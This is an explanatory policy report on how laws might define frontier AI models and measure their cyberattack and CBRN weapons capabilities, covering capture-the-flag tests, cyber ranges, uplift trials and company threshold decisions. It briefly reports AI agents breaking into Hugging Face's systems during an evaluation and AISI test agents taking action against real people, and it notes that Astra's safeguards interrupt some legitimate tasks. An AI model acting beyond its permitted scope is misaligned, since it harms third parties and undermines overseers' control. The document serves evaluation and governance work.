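Most definitions ignore a model's safeguards. The 2023 order covered models regardless of their safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as applying "absent mitigation measures". In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument, but it lets the developer count them towards its duty to reduce risk.

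It seems right for a legal definition to assess a model's capabilities without counting its safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could add strong safeguards, fall outside the law's scope and then have no legal duty to maintain them.

The Seoul commitments instead refer to severe risks that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and they allow companies to take safeguards into account when setting thresholds. That makes sense for release decisions, because a company needs to know whether its protections are good enough.

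Testing a model without safeguards is hard because developers train many refusals into the model itself. Testers need a version without that training or a way to undo it. The 2023 order partly dealt with this by including models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. A more exact law would specify how much time, money and skill an easy modification can take.

### Defining by risk or by unfamiliarity

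*Legal Considerations* discusses two further options. One is to define frontier models by the risk they pose. This would exclude a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe, which none of the capability wordings reliably does. But Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad range, while a law needs a clear line. If the legal limit were a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year and experts' estimates ran from one in 100,000 to one in 100, a developer would not know whether its model was covered. A model's legal status could also change without any change to the model, for instance if society's defences improved.

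The other option is to cover models that regulators do not yet understand. American chemical law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a company needs the agency's clearance to manufacture one that isn't on the list. An AI law could cover each new model until regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. This approach fits the probable reasoning behind the 10^26 cutoff, and it would let an older model such as Grok 3 leave the category.

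However, a familiar model can still be dangerous. Regulators might understand it well enough to be certain that it helps people make weapons, so the law would need a separate rule for known dangers. It would also have to define a new model. A chemical can be identified by its structure, but developers revise their models constantly, and a modest update can add an important skill. According to *Legal Considerations*, lawmakers would probably need either a proxy for unfamiliarity, which could well be compute again, or a regulator with the power to classify models case by case.

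Arnold and Bernardo suggest a more limited use of the same idea. A law could cover models on some other basis and then exempt a model from certain duties if it had not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of use.

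## How can help with cyberattacks be measured against a threshold?

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber describes a model that attacks well-defended systems without human help. Amazon's safety policy instead describes a model that gives a "moderately skilled actor" substantial help in finding and exploiting new software flaws. Testers can check for OpenAI's level by giving the model a target and no human help. For Amazon's, they need to compare how well similar people do with and without the model.

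### Working alone and helping a person

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most large AI companies have policies that cover, in some form, both models that significantly help people with little expertise and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. The companies describe the amount of help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that this wording leaves each developer to judge how much is too much.

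The most direct way to measure help is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model and the other ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. This is slow and expensive. Researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in beginners' success rate from 5% to 25%, the invented figures used earlier. If the task took 20 hours, that would be 2,000 hours of work, and the developer might release a better model before anyone had analysed the results. An automated test of the model alone can run over a weekend, and testers can repeat it on the next model. This is probably the main reason most published results are about what a model does alone.

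A model that can carry out an attack alone can clearly help beginners, because they only have to type the instruction. Failure is much harder to interpret, because a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may still save several days for an expert who can get it past the obstacle. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), security researchers usually work with models this way, choosing where to look and steering the model away from dead ends. A law that refers to uplift but relies on tests of the model alone could therefore miss models that are dangerous only in skilled hands. Company policies have a similar gap. The Forum notes that they mostly concern beginners and contain little about skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm.

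California's law largely avoids this mismatch. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and tests of a model working alone fit that wording quite well.

### Isolated challenges and simulated networks

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" challenges. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The UK's AISI has a suite of 95 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

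Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps across many computers. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

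In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These are the main results from the three ranges:

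| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** (industrial control systems) | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
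| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several qualifications to the Zero Energy result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model or a human guide could have improved them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

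### The length of task a model can complete

Another approach measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. AISI estimates this time for each task in its narrow suite, then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

This produces a single number that AISI can track from one model to the next. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the estimate at 4.7 months by February 2026, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering.

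Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. By May 2026, about eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the speed if Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model of its time, but the gap between eight months and nearly two years is large.

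Most people would understand a legal threshold in hours, such as "completes eight-hour attacks 80% of the time", more easily than a benchmark score. But only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few people on them. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. AISI could not have used these tasks to apply a 40-hour threshold, and the result on a single task could have determined whether a model near an eight-hour threshold qualified.

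### The cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring how much a model reduces the time, money or skill an attack requires. They divide an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to stealing data or doing damage. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. Then they used records of real breaches and interviews with experts to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill.

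Help with a cyberattack reduces its total cost most when it addresses a bottleneck. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find a usable flaw and $10,000 to research the target (invented figures). A model that cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 90% reduces the total to $46,000, while one that cuts the cost of research by 90% reduces it only to $91,000.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation. Testers would keep a basket of typical attacks, update it as attackers changed their methods, and track how much a model lowered the cost of carrying them out. For each bottleneck in an attack, they would record how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against other targets.

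This method comes closest to measuring uplift among those that test a model alone, because it compares an attack with AI to an attack without it. It also tests information gathering and avoiding detection. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests often neglected these stages and concentrated on exploiting flaws. But they acknowledge that estimating the cost of each stage without AI is partly a matter of judgement, and a developer near a legal threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimates. The method would also need new results for each model. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, but that result is weak evidence about models released in 2026.

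### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to that view the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI took precautions before it was sure whether Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its parameters and began monitoring all its agentic use for risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

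The system card, published with the model two days later, contains most of the evidence. OpenAI had retired the tests it used for the High level because models now scored too well on them. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected the model had learned about some old flaws in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

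Other tests compared the two models directly:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how compiled programs operate, with four tries each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

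The security company Irregular ran the last two. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported the largest improvement on the test with real systems.

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition came from longer trials against a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well protected. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

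Whether these results meet the definition is debatable. OpenAI's level requires previously unknown exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. The system card describes two successes against targets that OpenAI considered hardened, while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI chose the higher level despite the doubt, which was cautious and slowed it down. A company that wanted to avoid new duties could have argued from the same results that two systems aren't "many". Outsiders can't check the trials, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products while their makers fixed the flaws.

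Because of the finding, OpenAI released Astra with more training to refuse harmful requests and with monitors that can stop a task. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Not every delay was due to the finding. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

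### A sample legal test

A company can weigh many kinds of evidence and make a judgement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing so, since one test is unlikely to settle the matter. But a developer that wants to know whether a law applies needs something more definite. A simple version might read:

> A model is covered if it completes The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts with its safeguards disabled. In each attempt, it may use the tools supplied with the range and up to 100 million tokens, and it receives no human help after the first instruction.

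AISI's results roughly fit these terms. The newer version of Mythos Preview would qualify with six successes, while the April version and GPT-5.5 would fall short with three each. An update alone would therefore have brought Anthropic's model under the law.

Changing one term at a time gives quite different results:

| Change | Models that qualify | Models that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes in ten | Both versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | – |
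| Eight successes in ten | – | Both versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
| Cooling Tower as the task | – | Both versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
| Zero Energy as the task, no budget | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Zero Energy, $200 per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, probably GPT-6 Astra |
| Zero Energy, 50 million tokens per attempt | – | GPT-5.6 Sol, probably GPT-6.2 Astra |

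Ten attempts are too few for a fair legal test of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run has a 37% chance of at least five successes in ten, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 17% chance of falling short. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, those chances drop to about 3% and 2%. AISI's reported result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, for example, changed from two successes in ten to three. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a hundred attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The law should also specify how to count runs that break down before the end. GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run, so its success rate would be lower if unfinished runs counted as failures.

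GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look equally capable unless the law limits spending on the test. GPT-6 Astra's median cost for a solution was $429, so a $200 limit would probably leave it outside the law. But a limit in dollars is a poor choice, because the developer sets the price and could take its model outside the law by charging more. A limit in tokens is harder to manipulate, but it has to be high enough to show what the model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones. A real attacker with a valuable target might use far more tokens than that.

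Whether a model passes a test can depend on the tools it is given. OpenAI let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself in its longer trials, whereas AISI used fairly simple software for its narrow tasks. A model could pass with the first set-up and fail with the second. Internet access makes a test more realistic but also dangerous. AISI had given agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and in August 2026 it reported that some had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A legal test could instead supply an offline copy of public technical documents, though a model might do worse with that than with the live internet.

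The biggest change to the task would be to add people defending the network, which neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A law that covered only models able to get past such a team might apply to no models until someone built the test. It would also miss models that can defeat the many organisations without a good security team. The NCSC thinks the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones.

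The law could instead measure uplift, covering a model if beginners who use it complete the task at least 20 percentage points more often than beginners with a search engine. This would match the wording of many company policies, but the developer would need to run a controlled trial for every model. The result would also depend on who took part. Professionals might complete the task equally often with and without the model, but finish in a tenth of the time with it.

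### The same skills help defenders

A model that passed any of these tests would be very useful to network defenders. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often write a working exploit to prove the flaw is serious. After its trials of Astra, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. A test of whether a model can find flaws therefore can't show whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

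One response is to include defenders in the definition, as Meta's policy does with a threshold for finding and exploiting critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". This gets close to the actual harm, but it makes a model's status depend on how fast defenders work. The same model could fall below the threshold if software makers fix flaws within hours and above it if they take weeks.

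It seems better to define a model by what it can do and consider defenders when deciding who may use it. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme places fewer restrictions on approved security workers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. It completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Even with this access, it fully completed 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, because OpenAI wanted to keep blocking work outside the programme's purpose.

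People without approved access bear more of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Attackers could also pose as defenders or take over an approved account. The approach works only while the developer controls access, because attackers and defenders get the same version once a model's parameters are free to download.

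## How can expert-level help with CBRN weapons be measured?

No ethical test can end with a working CBRN weapon, so evaluators measure parts of the process and judge what the results mean for the whole. They can test cyberattack skills more directly, by checking whether a model can take control of a simulated network. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber ability.

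### Three meanings of expert-level help

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. That could mean at least three things:

- **Expert-level answers:** the model answers questions as well as an expert would.
- **Novice uplift:** a novice who uses the model gets results closer to an expert's.
- **Expert uplift:** experts who use the model can do something new.

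By May 2025, AI companies had agreed only on the importance of novice uplift, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are novice-uplift thresholds. Several companies also had thresholds for expert uplift, but companies did not fully agree on them. Amazon's threshold combined two of the standards by requiring expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon.

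The companies agreed on novice uplift but, as with cyberattacks, gave no number for how much help was too much. They also used different baselines. OpenAI used the tools of 2021, Anthropic the online resources of 2023, and Amazon whatever else was publicly available. The Forum sees a case for a fixed year but thinks it may become too inflexible.

A model can meet one of the three standards and miss another. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices access to models that did very well on biology benchmarks, but found no significant rise in the share who completed a series of laboratory tasks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that an unnamed model gave expert-level instruction on all four kinds of weapon but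 materially improved novices' plans for only one. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, as providing novice uplift but not the level of expert uplift in its policy. A law based on each standard would therefore cover different models:

| Model | Expert-level answers | Novice uplift | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading models of mid-2025** | Covered, on benchmarks | Not shown | Not tested |
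| **The model Gupta and colleagues tested** | Covered in all four domains | Covered for radiological weapons only | Not tested |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Covered, on virology questions | Covered, as a precaution | Near the border, but not covered under Anthropic's wording |
| **A tool that only designs proteins (hypothetical)** | Not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |

The last row matters because language models and biological design tools have different uses. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says language models spread competence to people who know what to ask, while designing dangerous new organisms takes specialised tools. That division is becoming less clear as AI agents learn to operate the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with these tools may have abilities that testers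 would miss by examining each alone. A law based on expert uplift would therefore need to specify which tools the model has during the test.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Question sets** | Whether the model knows what experts know | Whether a novice would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer |
| **Automated tasks** | Whether the model can complete a long piece of design work on a computer | Whether the design would work |
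| **Expert red-teaming** | How much specialists think the model adds | How much it would help anyone else |
| **Planning studies** | Whether people write better plans with the model | Whether they could carry them out |
| **Laboratory trials** | Whether people complete practical work | Whether they could get the materials, finish a weapon and use it |

Question sets are the cheapest method, but leading models now score too well on some of them for the results to be very informative. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, experts averaged 22%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 56%, and its earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47%. Both models scored more than twice the expert average, but these scores don't measure how dangerous the models are compared with a virologist. A low score may be more informative, because a model that can't answer such questions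 probably can't help a beginner solve the same problems.

Automated tasks come closer to real work, but their scores can mislead. In one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 77%, below both the 80% that Anthropic considers notable and the 81% of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned points, rather than to weaker virology skills. A law covering models that score at least 80% on that task would have included the older model but not the newer one. Anthropic also plans to drop another automated test because its evaluators worry that the test rejects some valid designs and accepts some that wouldn't work.

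Expert red-teamers can judge things that no answer key covers, but they may disagree widely. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts gave it about a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so a legal threshold of 3 would cover the model only if the median were used.

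Combining several kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that it is still unclear which combination is enough.

### A planning study with 527 participants

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tried to turn novice uplift into a rule that other evaluators could apply. They recruited 527 people with limited relevant education. In every domain except nuclear, participants needed at least one college-level course in a related subject but could not hold a degree in it. The researchers gave each person a fictional attacker's profile, a goal and a budget, and asked for a written plan.

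One group wrote plans using a search engine and no language model. Another used the model from the start. A crossover group wrote plans with the search engine on the first day, then revised them with the model on the second. This design tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security rated each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated how likely it was to succeed, without knowing whether its author had used the model.

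The model counted as providing "material uplift" if at least one of these measures rose enough in both comparisons. Each rise had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on the 11-point scales or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether experts rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level, and whether the plans seemed reliable enough to work.

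| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Pass mark for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| **Biological** | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| **Radiological** | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| **Nuclear** | No | 26% | 8% (acquiring and moving material) | 17% |

Expert-level answers and novice uplift need separate tests, as the chemical results show most clearly. Experts rated more of the model's chemical instruction than its radiological instruction as expert-level, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the rule. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the radiological finding would not have counted towards either.

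Setting the rule in advance is a strength because it stops the developer from choosing a convenient interpretation after seeing the results. But some of the pass marks look odd. Gupta and colleagues based the reliability marks on how often past plots had succeeded. The radiological mark is low because only 3 of 42 recorded plots led to an attack, compared with 214 of 387 chemical plots. The radiological plans would have fallen far short of the chemical mark of 55%. The reliability check also uses only plans written with the model, so it can't measure how much the model contributed to their reliability.

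The ten-point minimum is also hard to meet when success is unlikely. The technical experts gave biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if they had given plans written without it a 0% chance, the increase would have been only seven points. The model could still have qualified on accuracy or completeness, but a large relative increase in a small chance of catastrophe would not have been enough by itself.

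In the comparison of revised plans, the crossover group had an extra four-hour session as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement may therefore have come partly from the extra time. Requiring a rise in both comparisons guards against counting that part as uplift, but it also excludes a model that helps people only with revisions.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' probabilities are informed guesses. The results also describe the model before its developer added training data and filters to reduce the radiological uplift. When retested after those changes, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. If a legal definition ignored safeguards, the first result would matter more than the retest.

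### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do practical work, which planning studies leave out. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled virus production, using a harmless virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

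Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

So few people finished that two more in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead of the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they estimate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a rise to about 12%.

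A company or court could not use this result to decide whether a model crosses a threshold of "significant" novice uplift. If "significant" meant doubling the completion rate, the result would be consistent with a model well above the threshold or well below it. By the standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. With two groups and up to 156 hours per person, a single test would take up to about 100,000 hours of laboratory work.

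The partial results are somewhat more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers included all participants. On the core task that participants completed most often, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

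Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. This analysis is probably the best summary of the trial, but they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test specified beforehand.

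Other methods have given larger estimates, according to a comparison by Gupta and colleagues. In a small 2025 trial by Anthropic, the ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI helps less when people have to work with their hands. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

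The disagreement affects how companies classify models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that in May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Opus 4 as having reached the company's novice threshold. Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on completion. Anthropic classified the model this way as a precaution, and the trial was too small to prove the classification wrong.

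We can't tell from the trial how much the models of 2026 would help, because its participants mostly used models released by June 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only partway through. The models often gave wrong technical details in one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. People have also had more practice with AI since then, and agents can now run some of the tools themselves. Each of these changes should increase uplift, though better answers may do little for someone who lacks manual laboratory skills. As of October 2026, there appeared to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

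The trial could also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Anthropic's decisions on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic made its 2026 decisions by weighing many results together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that version 3.2 of the company's safety policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model has reached a threshold. Gupta and colleagues took the opposite approach.

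In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, though it wrote that being fully confident was difficult. The evidence included strong scores on automated tests and experts' reports that the model gave specific, usable information that could save even specialists a lot of time. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to rule it out for this one.

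Deciding whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 was harder. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short but was "near the border".

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise in which teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outscored every team that had one. The graders estimated that each team's plan would otherwise have taken between 40 and 95 working days.

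Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the exercise was very small. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure the gap between specialists and non-specialists without it.

The evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 was mostly about its judgement. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, preferred overcomplicated designs, and went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because models tend to do worse in real work.

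Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Many people would call that expert uplift, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold, which requires a model to replace the rarest experts. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company policies, the previous wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under a literal reading of the earlier text.

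Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. For Mythos 5.1, it repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three non-specialist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The new model was modestly more capable overall, so the change is probably due to the people involved and the small number of teams. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave overconfident estimates, two weaknesses it had not counted against Mythos 5 in June.

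*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts. It also suggests that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. It calls for third parties to check the chemical and biological findings, as they had for some other risks.

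### Warning levels between the thresholds

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but still added filters that restrict advanced biological research and planned to give vetted users wider access. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the decision, uses this to argue that thresholds like CB-2 are too far from the available evidence to guide safeguards by themselves. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 and adding levels between them.

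According to this argument, a company can show that a model hasn't reached CB-2 by identifying one step of weapons development where the model is weak, but to show that it has, the company needs evidence about the whole process, which it can't ethically test. Companies will therefore tend to conclude that a model falls short, even if they are acting in good faith.

This describes the CB-2 decisions quite well, but for CB-1 Anthropic assumed that a capable model had reached the threshold unless there was strong evidence otherwise. The direction of the bias depends on which conclusion needs proof. A law could correct for the bias by stating which side has to prove its case.

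Warning levels would instead depend on the bottlenecks in developing a weapon. A company might commit to adding safeguards if a model cut the time for one difficult step by a set amount, or if users no longer had to correct much of its work, both of which evaluators can measure. Companies would have less room to reinterpret the results, and outsiders could see why safeguards had changed. Some policies already had intermediate levels. In 2025, for example, Microsoft had a Medium level for a model that gave an existing expert some help with a known threat.

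The proposal doesn't set specific levels, and small tests would make the results unstable. If a warning applied when non-specialists with a model outscored specialists in the crop exercise, Mythos 5 would have triggered it in June, but the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1 would not have in September. Larger tests would help, as would keeping a warning on a developer's later models unless there is good evidence for removing it.

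Publishing the levels could also help attackers, who could learn from a precise list of bottlenecks which steps matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* raises this concern about biological testing in general and proposes three tiers of disclosure. A regulator could keep the exact triggers confidential and publish only the level a model had reached, but outsiders would then have to trust that the regulator had applied them correctly.

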